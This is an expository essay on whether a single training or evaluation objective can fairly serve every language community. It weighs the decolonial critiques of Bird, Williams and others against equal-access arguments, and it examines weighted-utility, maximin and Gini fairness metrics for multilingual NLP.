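# Can one objective fairly serve every language community? The decolonial critique of universal design in language technology

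## What would it mean to build language technology for one objective?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Early NLP programs followed grammar rules that people wrote by hand. Since the 1990s, most programs have learnt statistical patterns from large collections of text and recorded speech. The best-known products are speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots. More basic tools, such as keyboards and spelling checkers, matter at least as much to people whose language lacks them.

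The world has some 7,000 languages, and for decades language technology served only the largest. Developers now try to cover well over a thousand with a single system. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents open-source speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, including Lithuanian, Yanomamö and Gwich'in. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) does the same for machine translation.

Scholars disagree about whether one objective can fairly guide a language technology system for everyone it covers. Decolonial critics, who study patterns of power that began under colonial rule and persist in present practice, say that the objective comes from outside the communities it affects and suits the people who set it. To judge that charge, we first need to know what "one objective" means.

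### How a system gets its objective

To train a speech recogniser, a developer supplies hours of recordings, each with a written transcript. The program predicts a transcript, compares it with the correct one, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct one more probable next time. The system's objective is the quantity it maximises, in this case the probability of the correct transcript. More broadly, "objective" can also mean the test score that a research team works to raise, or a stated goal such as "a translator for every language".

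Chatbots need a further training step because a conversation has no set of correct answers to check against. People compare pairs of answers, a second program (a reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' preferences thus become part of what the chatbot is trained to maximise.

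Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. For speech recognition, the usual rule is word error rate, which is the number of words the system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give an error rate of 20 per cent. The calculation is the same for Lithuanian and Yanomamö. This is much of its appeal, because researchers can combine the scores of many languages into one figure and treat a better figure as progress.

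That figure doesn't depend on what people want the language for. In *It's how you do things that matters*, Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024) object to using accuracy benchmarks as stand-ins for usefulness to a community. They also report a decolonial demand that researchers question the "utility functions" of their projects. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for someone. Word error rate isn't a utility function by itself, but it becomes one when somebody assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same to every community.

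### Tool, standard and values

People who speak of one objective for all languages may be making any of three claims. The first is that every language should have the same tools, meaning the same kinds of product. The second is that products should be judged everywhere by the same standard, or evaluation criterion. The third is that products' outputs should express the same moral and social values in every language, for instance about what is polite, private or wrong. Universalism about values is the view that some values hold for all people, whatever their culture.

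In a hypothetical river valley, 3,000 people use their own language at home and in ceremonies, and a regional kind of English with nurses and shopkeepers.

- Suppose the valley takes the same chatbot as everyone else. People there judge it by whether teenagers who use it go on to talk more with their grandparents, so a fluent answer that saves a visit counts against it. They also have it refuse to tell stories that belong to particular families. They share the tool with the rest of the world, but neither the standard nor the values.
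- Suppose instead that the valley wants only a talking map of its place names. Its people check the map as any engineer would, by whether the right recording plays at the right spot. But the map hides burial sites from strangers, while the developer believes that knowledge should be open to all. Here only the standard is common ground.
- Or suppose that the valley and the developer agree on values such as honesty, privacy and care for children. The valley still wants nothing built in its language, and if a tool did arrive, people would judge it by whether it left the old speakers in charge of teaching.

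Much of the argument about language technology treats evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. If a critic finds a community with no use for machine translation, it does not follow that honesty is a Western value, or that a mistranslation in that community's language would not be a mistake. A defender can likewise show that accuracy means the same thing everywhere without showing that everyone should have a translator.

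"Different values" needs similar care, because it covers at least three sorts of difference. Communities differ in their aims for the language itself. Bird (2020), in *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, cites an Australian survey in which most people cared less about proficiency than about connection to language and culture, identity and wellbeing. (Steven Bird is a linguist and computer scientist in northern Australia who spent much of his career building such technology, and he is now its best-known critic from inside the field.)

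Communities also differ in their rules on who may share knowledge. In *Centering the Speech Community*, Bird and Yibarbuk (2024) point out that some communities regard a language as something its people own. On that view, a recording is not free for anyone to take, and the community has data sovereignty, meaning authority over data drawn from it.

Communities also differ in their moral and social views. Dean Yibarbuk, a senior elder in Arnhem Land in Australia's far north, explains in the same paper that visitors to his home settlement should address him by his skin name (the name of his place in the kinship system) or by a word for how they are related to him. Calling him "Dean" there is rude, though it is fine in town. A chatbot that greeted him there by his first name would be rude even if its grammar were perfect. Disagreements over duties to kin or the authority of elders are similar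 but matter more.

### A call in Paris and an answer to it

The European Language Resources Association (ELRA) stated the universal aim unusually plainly in December 2019, when it helped organise Language Technologies for All, a conference UNESCO hosted in Paris. In a passage Bird quotes, ELRA declared that "Everyone should have the possibility to get access to Language Technologies" in their native languages. It predicted that languages without the technologies would be "less and less used", while those that gained from machine translation would be used more. On its conference page, *Language Technologies for All*, ELRA said that under 2 per cent of languages had any such technology and warned that the rest were in danger of digital extinction, "if not complete extinction".

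The call combines a claim about what people are owed with a forecast about what keeps languages alive, and the forecast is weaker. Bird answers that after 25 years there is little evidence that documenting languages has done much to save them, and that survival depends on many things, including whether parents pass the language on. His evidence is about archives and dictionaries, so it applies to translation software only by analogy. Still, it was up to the organisers to support the forecast, and the call offers no evidence for it.

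Lorna Wanosts'a7 Williams, of the Lil'wat First Nation in western Canada, spoke at that conference after more than fifty years of work on Indigenous languages. In Bird's telling, her audience of 300 had sat through two days of "tech-evangelism", but she did not urge her community to join in. She said that templates, guidelines and university courses follow the lines of a colonising language. She saw the task as working out how to speak, teach and maintain Indigenous languages "from our ways, from our perspective, from our point of view".

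Her whole speech was more mixed than that. The Wellness Almanac's *Dr Lorna Wanosts’a7 Williams delivers the keynote speech in Paris* (2019) includes long extracts, which show that the passage Bird quotes is about teaching. She then said that technologies rest on Western ideologies, "mostly from the English world", which made it hard to say they could work in her people's favour. But she also recalled hearing ancestral stories on old wax cylinders, and hoped technology might reach 60,000 students in British Columbia who live away from their language homelands. She asked the technologists in the room not to assume that they knew, and to work alongside Indigenous people.

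The written version, *Wa7 szum'in'stum' ti nqweleutenlhkalha Technology Help and Hindrance in Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Williams, 2019), also describes technology as both a help and a hindrance. When Williams's community began to write its language, the English typewriter shaped the spelling it chose. Then someone recut the type ball of an IBM machine, and people could print their own schoolbooks. They could not type the language on computers until two seventeen-year-olds, one in Ontario and one in Australia, made keyboards for the Indigenous languages of both countries. Williams also notes that some Indigenous peoples refuse writing altogether because it changes the language and the relationships around it. She calls those who are spreading their own vision of human connectivity "the new colonizers".

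Her answer leaves open which tools to use, but she disputes who sets the aim and who judges the result. UNESCO has since moved somewhat closer to her position. The consultation draft of its *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era* (2025) asks everyone involved to honour communities' decisions about technology and data. It also aims to "drive the widespread adoption" of language technologies. These aims are in tension because each community that declines makes adoption less widespread. They are compatible only if universal access means offering the technologies to every community and letting each decide whether to use them.

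### Institutional, contact and local languages

Bird's main objection to the 2019 call is that it treats all languages as if they served the same purpose. In *Must NLP be Extractive?*, he counts about 500 institutional languages, which have standard spelling, schooling and mass media, and about 6,500 local languages, which are mainly oral and serve one community or region. People who speak a local language usually deal with outsiders in a contact language, often a regional variety of an institutional one. He writes that they ask an elder for information in the local language instead of looking it up. He therefore thinks speech recognition and machine translation should be built for contact languages rather than local ones.

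His example is Kunwinjku, which has about 2,000 speakers in Arnhem Land. They use Aboriginal English with the outside world, and Bird and Yibarbuk report that in several years of shared work, nobody expressed a need for machine translation. This evidence comes from one small population, though most designers of universal schemes have consulted fewer people. Contact languages get little attention. Nigerian Pidgin has over 100 million speakers but poor technical support. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) attributes this poor support partly to stigma and partly to a belief that ancestral languages matter more to the world's heritage.

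The counts are less reliable than they look. Bird and Yibarbuk take theirs from Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of languages: 490 institutional, 5,241 oral and still learnt by children, and 1,437 oral and no longer learnt by them. But their oral languages include 1,637 that the catalogue labels "developing", which Ethnologue's *Language Development* defines as having a standardised literature that some people already use. Without those, the oral group shrinks to about 5,000. Ethnologue also ranks languages by endangerment first, so it classes a language with well-established writing as threatened if families are giving it up. The figure of 6,500 therefore partly measures decline rather than orality.

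Even the number of languages is uncertain. Damián Blasi, who is helping UNESCO catalogue languages, explains why in SAPIENS's *Tackling the Impossibility—and Necessity—of Counting the World’s Languages*. Under a common rule, two ways of speaking are one language if their speakers understand at least 70 per cent of each other's talk, but how much they understand varies with the topic, and politics often overrides the rule. For example, Mandarin and Yue are considered dialects of Chinese although their speakers cannot understand each other.

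Bird (2022) concedes much of this in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*. He says that he does not mean to confine any language to one category, that Quechua and Nahuatl have communities in New York, and that the term "local language" wrongly suggests a thing with clear edges. The division works better for sorting uses of language than for sorting languages, as one of his own stories shows. It involves Yorùbá, an institutional language with tens of millions of speakers. A scholar told him that a translation app would let a friend in Switzerland learn ancestral cooking from her grandmother in Nigeria. Bird asked which of more than twenty Yorùbá dialects the app would speak, and how it would handle kitchen words that have no translation and remarks that only the family would understand. The friend already mixed some Yorùbá into her English and wanted to learn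 more, so he sketched a tool that would help her do that.

### The case for equal access

Human rights offer a better defence of the universal aim than the forecast about extinction. UNESCO makes this case in its concept note for the Paris meeting, *International Conference Language Technologies for All (LT4All)* (2019). Public services, schooling and work increasingly reach people through devices. People do not choose their first language, but those who cannot use a device in the language they know best get less from all of these or have to depend on others. euangeleo, a participant in the 2025 follow-up conference, reports in *Language Technologies FOR ALL* that a speaker asked listeners to imagine a smart speaker that no longer responds to their language and a messaging app that no longer transcribes it. By that account, more than a billion people already live this way.

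A defender can add that offering speakers a translator doesn't force them to use it, while not building one leaves them without the choice. Leaving small languages out also has a colonial history. Williams writes that her people's languages nearly disappeared because they were told that life in this world required the colonisers' languages, and that technology still follows that pattern. On this reading, reserving the full set of tools for 500 languages would repeat that exclusion, even if the motives were kinder.

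Safety is the hardest test for anyone who disagrees with building for one objective. Bird argues that a tsunami warning in a few standardised languages already reaches many people, and that bilingual people pass it on to the rest, so these bilingual speakers need better support for their variety of the contact language. He adds that a correct translation can still do harm. Officials told Aboriginal people in overcrowded houses to stand apart, when "stay in your family groups" would have made sense. Villagers on the Indonesian island of Flores were told to run to higher ground, where landslides would have killed them.

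Those examples are strong evidence against sending one fixed message everywhere, but much weaker evidence against translation. Even a sound warning has to reach people, and one relayed through neighbours is slowest to reach an old person who lives alone and speaks little of the contact language. For that person, a direct warning in the local language could be worth more than everything else the technology does.

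The equal-access case therefore survives Bird's criticism, at least for some tools and some people, but it does not settle how much each tool is worth to different people. Suppose a developer could raise translation benchmark scores equally for the river valley's language and for that of a neighbouring people who have asked for better translation for years. People in the valley would hardly notice the improvement. Is it fair to count the two gains as equal, and if not, who has the standing to say what each is worth?

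## How do researchers measure what a language community gains?

Researchers who compare hundreds of languages use test scores and population figures to estimate what a better translator would be worth to each community, because they can't ask every one. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) developed a method for this in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, and other researchers soon adopted it.

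### From test scores to one global figure

The calculation has three steps. The first turns a test score into a "utility" between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the best possible score, so a system that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly has a utility of 0.6. When a scale has no reachable maximum, Blasi and his co-authors divide by the highest score anyone has reported. Machine translation, for example, is scored on a scale called BLEU, which reflects how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. The highest reported score is 70, for translation between Serbian and Croatian, which are very similar, so a system that scores 35 has a utility of 0.5.

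The second step gives each language a weight, which they call its demand. If n is the number of speakers, then:

demand weight = n^τ ÷ (the sum of n^τ over all languages)

The exponent τ (tau) controls how much a language's number of speakers affects its weight. At τ = 1, a language's weight is its share of all speakers, so every person counts equally. At τ = 0, n^τ is 1 for any population, so all languages have the same weight. Between 0 and 1, weight rises with population, but less than proportionally.

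The third step multiplies each language's utility by its weight and adds up the results:

M_τ = the sum over all languages of (demand weight × utility)

M_τ is 0 if nobody benefits and 1 if the technology is perfect in every language. Here is the calculation for three imaginary languages.

| Language | Speakers | Utility | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.5 | Weight at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
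| A | 100 million | 0.9 | 0.9900 | 0.901 | 0.333 |
| B | 1 million | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.090 | 0.333 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.333 |
| **M_τ** | | | **0.896** | **0.857** | **0.500** |

The same technology looks nearly finished at τ = 1 and half finished at τ = 0. If a developer raises C's utility from 0.1 to 0.6, M rises by 0.167 at τ = 0 but by only about 0.00005 at τ = 1. The developer could get the same gain at τ = 1 by raising A's utility from 0.9 to 0.90005.

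So τ largely determines which language a developer should work on next. One way to rank languages is by unmet demand, a language's weight multiplied by its distance from a perfect score. A comes first if τ is above about 0.35, even though it already has the best technology. B comes first if τ is between about 0.13 and 0.35, and C only below that. Blasi and colleagues found the same kind of shift with real languages. Weighting by population put Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish at the top. A balanced weighting favoured languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, and counting languages equally favoured small ones such as Warlpiri and North Sami. Data can't show which τ is right, because the choice depends on whether developers owe the benefit to people or to languages.

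### A gain that nobody wanted

Suppose now that the people who speak C had decided against the tool, and the developer built it anyway. M would rise by exactly as much as before at every τ, because it rises whenever any language's score rises, and the formula calculates demand from the number of speakers, not from what they want. Likewise, if the river valley and its neighbours have equal populations, they get equal weights at every τ, although only the neighbours asked for better translation.

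The paper defines utility as something that users receive, and an unused tool gives them nothing. A defender could instead read M as a measure of what is on offer, which would make the rise for C accurate, since the tool now exists and nobody has to use it. But a community may object to the making of the tool, for instance to a developer's use of its recordings, and then offering it does harm even if it goes unused.

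Blasi and his co-authors acknowledge other limits. People may not benefit equally from the same score, the link between scores and "true" utility may be complex and non-linear, and a better score does not guarantee an improvement that users notice. They also say that they are not trying to replace a close study of what each group needs. But none of these caveats covers refusal. Even if the link between scores and utility were non-linear, M would still rise for C as long as higher scores meant higher utility.

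Several more value judgements go into the arithmetic:

- Someone picks the tasks. The paper covers six, and three of them, such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, are things that ordinary users rarely or never meet. A talking map of place names would add nothing to M.
- Someone fixes the two ends of the scale. For synthetic speech, the authors set the worst language's utility at 0, so its speakers count as getting nothing, however usable the voice is.
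- Someone decides who belongs to a language. The authors assume that each one has a standard version which all its speakers understand and accept. People who regard a language as theirs but no longer speak it are not in the headcount, and a language with no speakers left has no weight at any τ above 0.
- Adding up lets one community's gain pay for another's loss. At τ = 1, moving A from 0.9 to 0.9001 outweighs taking C's tool away altogether.

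*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) turned the formula into a competition, ranking researchers by how much their submitted systems or test data raised weighted utility. It also listed the "most under-served" languages for each task, using τ = 0.4. The best-covered task was finding the names of people and places in text, where the submitted systems reached 0.449 when languages were weighted by population and 0.007 when every language counted equally.

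These figures scored a language as zero if it had no test. A new test could therefore raise a language's "utility" without giving its speakers anything new, and a tool that millions used every day added nothing unless someone submitted its results. This is how Mandarin, Spanish and Arabic ranked as the most under-served languages for machine translation. Song and colleagues concede that test performance is only loosely linked to real service, and that speakers of different languages may want different technologies.

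### Choosing between models

M_τ describes the state of a whole technology, but developers more often have to choose between two models, neither of which is better in every language. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, looked for principled ways to make this choice. A developer might, for example, be choosing between model X, which scores 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 in languages A, B and C, and model Y, which scores 0.75, 0.45 and 0.25.

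If one model were at least as good as the other in every language, it would be the obvious choice. Economists call this Pareto dominance, and neither X nor Y has it. The usual next step is the utilitarian one of choosing the model with the higher average, which is X, by 0.500 to 0.483. An egalitarian would want equal scores across languages, but Choudhury and Deshpande warn that insisting on equality can lead to a worse model overall. They prefer the philosopher John Rawls's maximin rule, which is to choose the model with the higher lowest score. That model is Y, whose lowest score is 0.25, compared with 0.10 for X. If the lowest scores tie, one compares the second lowest, and so on.

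They argue that maximin suits multilingual models because researchers build them largely to help languages with little data. They also prove that maximin is the cautious choice for someone who doesn't know how much weight each language deserves. An opponent who set the weights after seeing the model would put all the weight on the language the model serves worst, so X guarantees only 0.10 and Y guarantees 0.25.

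That proof supports less than it seems to. With the populations in the table, X beats Y at every τ from 0 to 1, because A never weighs less than C. Uncertainty about the weights favours Y only if you think a small language might deserve more weight than a large one. Anyone who thinks so already cares most about the worst off, so the proof gives them little further reason to choose Y.

Whether models are ranked by their average score or their lowest score sometimes matters a great deal. On a test of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, two models of the time, XLM-R and MMTE, averaged 72.6 and 72.3 per cent across languages, but their lowest scores were 15.9 and 43.1. Comparing only the averages would suggest a tie and miss a language in which XLM-R was close to useless. On another set of nine tasks, a model called Unicoder had the highest average on seven and the best lowest score on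 seven, so the two rules mostly gave the same result.

Rawls proposed his principle for a society's main institutions taken together, not for individual models, and applying it to one model at a time can leave the worst off with less. For example, a developer might build a translator and a speech recogniser for two language communities. For each tool, the developer can choose a model that scores 0.3 in both languages, or one that scores 0.7 in one language and 0.2 in the other. Maximin selects the even model both times, so each community gets two tools at 0.3. But if one uneven model favours the first community and the other favours the second, choosing both would give each community one tool at 0.7 and one at 0.2. Each community's total would then be 0.9 instead of 0.6, if scores on different tools can be added at all.

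The objection is weaker against a single model that does every task for hundreds of languages, because the choice of that model determines most of what a community gets from language technology. Even so, the speakers of the worst-served language are not necessarily the worst-off people, since they may be prosperous and bilingual.

### Measuring inequality

Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average gap between the scores of every possible pair of languages (including each language paired with itself), divided by twice the mean score. The result is 0 if all scores are equal and close to 1 if only one of many languages scores above 0. Model X has a Gini coefficient of 0.356 and model Y has 0.230, so Y's scores are more equal across languages.

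Khanuja and colleagues chose the Gini coefficient because it has six properties they wanted. For example, it falls when a high-scoring language loses points to a low-scoring one, rises when someone adds a language with a score of zero, and stays the same if every score doubles. The last property is also a weakness. A model Z that scores 0.25 in all three languages has a perfect coefficient of 0, yet nobody does better with Z than with Y, and speakers of A and B do much worse. Maximin with its tie-break ranks Y above Z. So does an index from the economist Amartya Sen, which multiplies the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient and gives Y 0.372, X 0.322 and Z 0.250.

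The team calculated the coefficient for 23 languages of India, including English, and got about 0.76 even for the best models. They compared this with estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income. The coefficient barely differed between models, so they concluded that none had yet addressed the disparity.

Another possible reason is that test data for question answering existed in only four of the 23 languages. If the other nineteen count as zero, the coefficient cannot fall below 19/23, or 0.83, however well a model performs in the four. The paper reports 0.83 for every model, so the coefficient mostly measured which languages had test data. The lack of tests is a form of neglect, and the paper calls for more tests, but a better model could not have fixed it.

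### What leaderboards reward

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their test results. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, the central complaint is that a model can climb the table without becoming more useful. They list three reasons:

- Only overtaking counts. Where the top model is 92 per cent accurate, the table gives nobody much reason to build a small one that manages 85 per cent, though that may be all some people can run.
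- Running costs don't count. A model can reach first place and still be too big or too slow for most people.
- A model gets no credit for coping with unfamiliar text or for treating groups of people equally well, unless the test happens to check.

The "users" in that paper are people who build products with language models, and it says little about speakers. The argument about cost applies to speakers at least as strongly, because a model that won't run on a cheap phone is useless to someone who has no other device. Khanuja and her co-authors therefore scored speed and memory too. The smaller version of MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, beat the larger one on this measure when averaged across four tasks.

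Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to publish such costs and let each reader set the weights. They also suggest measuring what a group of users values by asking what they would pay for an improvement, or by recording which models they choose. Both methods would need changes before being used with language communities, because willingness to pay depends on wealth and people cannot choose a tool that nobody has made. A record of choices between models also doesn't show whether someone wanted none of them.

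Chatbot Arena, a widely cited ranking, lets users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public collection of Arena data and found that 76.3 per cent of the prompts were in English. They compared this with an estimate that English speakers make up 25.9 per cent of internet users. The comparison is rough, because many people write to chatbots in English to get better results. Still, votes on English conversations are weak evidence of how well a chatbot answers in Igbo.

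The same audit shows that counting questions by country can overstate how well a benchmark covers a country outside the rich world. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions from OpenAI, has 128 questions about Colombia, but 117 of them ask when a municipality was founded, and Zahra and colleagues trace all 117 to one contributor.

### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

The papers on M_τ, maximin and Gini date from 2021 to 2023, and the models they tested are long out of date. None of the three measures has replaced the plain average. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers still give a score for each language and an unweighted mean, and only occasionally a Gini coefficient.

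An unweighted mean is M_τ at τ = 0, except that it leaves out untested languages instead of counting them as zero. If nobody tests language C, the average for A, B and C rises from 0.50 to 0.70. Leaving languages out therefore makes the technology look better than it is, whereas the zeros in GlobalBench made it look worse.

Germany's development ministry and its partners run a prominent public dashboard that reports average scores. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes how the dashboard tests new models daily in up to 200 languages. It rescales the results of each task and takes the mean, first over tasks and then over languages or models. At the time, it used ten questions for each combination of model, task and language, so one wrong answer lowered the score for that combination by ten percentage points. The developers showed the dashboard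 to four people from industry, a smaller firm, government and a charity, who liked its simplicity but complained that academic tests may not predict how well an application works in a given language.

Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) try to make averages fairer in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They estimate what a typical model scores on each task in each language, then divide a model's actual score by that estimate. They consider a model fair if these ratios vary little between languages. The method corrects some errors in plain averages. For example, Haitian Creole ranked among the ten best-served languages because the only test that included it was easy, and it dropped to 34th after the correction.

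But the estimate comes from existing models. If they all perform poorly in language C, typically scoring 0.1, then a model that scores 0.1 there fully meets this standard. The three authors call this equal opportunity, given the resources that exist, but it does not explain why the resources are so unequal. They also acknowledge that their method, like most, assumes that higher scores mean greater utility.

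Researchers still use the Gini coefficient mainly in studies of costs and resources. Chatbots process text in fragments called tokens, and a language that needs more tokens for the same sentence is slower and more expensive to use. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) applies the coefficient to the average number of tokens per sentence in each language. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) apply it to the number of models developers have posted for each language on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They get 0.910, and 0.966 if they count only models for a single language.

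Occhini and colleagues track the spread of conversational AI by counting the speakers whose language has at least one ready-to-use model. This amounts to weighting by population (τ = 1) with a utility of either 0 or 1, so a barely usable chatbot counts as much as an excellent one. They also propose an index of how ready each language community is for language AI, which combines 29 features covering existing AI resources, digital infrastructure, and social and economic conditions. They set the weights with the help of a worldwide survey of experts. The index is meant to guide funding, but a community can be ready in all these respects and still not want the technology.

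### Finding neglect

These measures are much better at detecting neglect than benefit. Blasi and his co-authors found that the wealth of a language's speakers predicts the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers does. Papers that covered more languages were not cited more often, so researchers had little career incentive to broaden their work. These findings suggest that technology does not simply go where most people need it.

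Newer figures show the same pattern. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models on Hugging Face as Igbo, with about 31 million. Microsoft offered translation for Klingon, a language invented for the Star Trek films, in May 2013, when Somali and Igbo had no machine translation. English has gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gain about four, and Occhini's team found that the gap widened between 2020 and 2025. These counts measure effort rather than service, since a posted model may be poor or unused. But quality also tends to be lower for languages with less data. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models and found that average scores rose from 0.42 for the languages with the least data to 0.70 for those with the most. Largely the same languages were hardest for all the models, so the gaps are unlikely to be the fault of one company's product.

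None of this requires a precise value for anyone's utility, only the safe assumption that many of the 31 million people who speak Igbo would use a good translator if they had one. That assumption is not safe for a community of 3,000, where a score near zero could mean either that developers ignored the community or that the community turned them away.

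## What does the decolonial critique argue, and does the argument hold?

Decolonial critics offer a reason why the usual measures cannot distinguish neglect from refusal. They argue that the people who design a measure mistake their own society's aims for everyone's, and that colonial history largely determined which societies those designers come from. Latin American sociologists and philosophers developed the idea decades ago, without computers in mind. Their original version is more compatible with universal values than its reputation suggests.

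### Colonialism and coloniality

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007), in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, distinguishes colonialism from coloniality. Colonialism is formal rule over another people, and it has ended almost everywhere. Coloniality is the ranking of peoples and their knowledge that colonial rule produced and that outlived it. In his account, colonisers first suppressed how conquered peoples produced and recorded knowledge, while taking whatever they found useful in mining and farming. Then they imposed their own forms of expression, which they later taught to a selected few to draw them into the institutions of rule. Eventually they needed less force, because people came to want European culture, which "gave access to power".

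If domination shapes people's wishes, it complicates any study of what they want from technology, because a community's request for the same tools as everyone else may not be entirely its own. This idea is plausible, but critics can use it to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them.

Quijano also objects to the picture of history as a single line from primitive to civilised, with Europe ahead and everyone else behind. Bird finds a similar line in language technology, where researchers call a language "under-resourced" if it lacks what the major Western languages have. They differ about writing, though. Bird treats oral languages as complete in themselves and dislikes the label "unwritten". Quijano argues that conquest left the high cultures of the Americas "condemned to orality" by destroying their own formal means of expression. On that view, a lack of writing can be a colonial injury, and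 a people might reasonably want technology that helps repair it.

In *Decolonizing Methodologies* (1999), the Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith describes research from the perspective of the people being studied. She calls "research" one of the dirtiest words in the Indigenous vocabulary. In passages that Schwartz (2022) quotes in *Primum Non Nocere*, she complains that research told Indigenous people what they already knew and gave them useless advice, but "made careers for people who already had jobs". In the book's opening lines, which Reynolds (2023) reproduces in *Heart of the Matter*, she writes that she speaks from the position of the colonised and chooses to privilege it.

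### Universal claims and who makes them

In *Decolonizing Western Uni-versalisms* (2012), Ramón Grosfoguel, a sociologist at Berkeley, finds that kind of openness missing from most Western philosophy. He thinks a universal claim can be "abstract" because it purports to hold at all times and places, or because the person making it writes as though from no particular place, body or position of power. He holds that nobody can make a timeless claim without also hiding where they speak from. He argues that later philosophers gave up some of the timelessness but still hid where they spoke from. Kant tied knowledge to space and time, yet attributed full reason mainly to white European men. Marx tied ideas to social class, yet took the European worker as his model and prescribed communism to everybody.

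Language technology research has a similar habit of leaving English unnamed. Schwartz searched 9,602 abstracts from the main journals and conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body. Some 83 per cent named no language, which nearly always meant English. Eleven mentioned an Indigenous language of North America, two mentioned one from Australia, and none mentioned one from South America. Abstracts are short, and omitting a language's name is not the same as claiming a result for every language, but a researcher working on Quechua could hardly leave the name out.

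Still, Grosfoguel links the two sorts of abstraction too closely. Smith declares her standpoint, yet what she says about research can be true for everyone. Likewise, a developer can admit that three engineers in one city chose the test and still be right that the system mistranslated a sentence. The admission gives other people a reason to ask whether the test was a good one for them.

Walter Mignolo, an Argentine literary theorist, calls the alternative to a single universal "pluriversal". The anthropologist Arturo Escobar applied this idea of many coexisting worlds to design. Cooper and colleagues learn from Escobar that imagining other futures for a language means defending other worldviews, and that designers should attend to how they work with people as well as what they make.

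### From philosophy to speech recognition

*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) summarises how computer scientists took up the critique. In 2010 Lilly Irani and colleagues proposed "postcolonial computing", arguing that design can make Western ways of knowing look natural and all others deficient. In 2012 Paul Dourish and Scott Mainwaring extended this to computers built into everyday surroundings, arguing that designers imagine them in Western settings and then send them everywhere with little attention to local history. In 2020 Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied the critique to AI, looking for exploitation, dispossession and the imposition of dominant ways of knowing.

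Cunningham and colleagues apply the decolonial critique to speech recognition. They call design choices such as the list of supported accents "linguistic policies", because they determine whose speech a machine will accept. When someone in Nairobi mixes Swahili and English, a recogniser may report low confidence because mixed sentences were rare in its training text, even if the speaker is fluent.

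Bird brought the critique into NLP in 2020, largely as a criticism of his own earlier work, which he says put capturing data ahead of local people's decisions. He criticizes the "zero resource scenario", in which researchers pretend to know nothing about a language except what some recordings contain. He retells a case in which a speech scientist asked a linguist for recordings and translations but didn't want the linguist's transcriptions or dictionary, or any contact with speakers. Bird answers that after centuries of missionaries and fieldwork there is always a word list, and that there may well be speakers to ask. The scenario has a technical rationale, since a method that works from almost nothing would work anywhere, but it defines the research problem in a way that leaves out the people with the most at stake.

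Schwartz turned the critique into four duties for researchers who want to work with Indigenous data:

- cognizance, or learning the colonial history first;
- beneficence, or delivering benefits that the community itself recognises as benefits;
- accountability, or reporting to its governing bodies as one would to a funding agency;
- non-maleficence, or above all doing no harm.

M_τ cannot measure benefit in this sense, since it ignores what speakers think of the tool.

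In *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*, Held, Harris and colleagues (2023) tried to measure coloniality by sorting about 58,000 papers according to where their authors' institutions were located. Western Europe and the British settler-colonial states, such as the United States and Australia, produced over 60 per cent of the papers throughout seven decades. The imbalance was larger at later stages of the work. South America and Africa have 16.4 per cent of the world's internet users, but researchers there wrote only 0.6 per cent of the papers that proposed new models and none of the 97 industry-track papers, which Held and colleagues used as a rough sign of who deploys systems.

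They also show how the choice of source text carries over into translated tests. XQuAD is a question-answering test translated from English into other languages. Of the 47 Wikipedia articles behind it, 13 are mainly about North America, 11 about Europe and one about Africa. A model can therefore do well on the Hindi version by knowing about North American topics such as the Super Bowl.

These figures are better evidence of who does the work than of why. A Kenyan researcher at Stanford counts as American, and there are only 97 papers. China produced 29.4 per cent of the modelling papers, which wealth and state investment could explain at least as well as colonial history could.

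Held and colleagues also use "coloniality" for two nearly opposite complaints. One is that developers leave out many languages. The other is that they impose technology on speakers of African American English. Automatic filters, for example, are more likely to mistake these speakers' posts for hate speech. Speakers of excluded languages may want more technology, while people who have had it imposed on them need the power to change it or turn it off.

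### Bird's ten assumptions

Bird's 2024 essay lists ten "dubious assumptions" behind the programme of language technology for all. Six concern what languages are like. Bird argues that the programme assumes languages have clear borders, that all of them should have a standard form, and that all have a standard spelling or would benefit from one. It also assumes that people read and write their home language, or ought to, and that they use a single language for everything and keep it unmixed.

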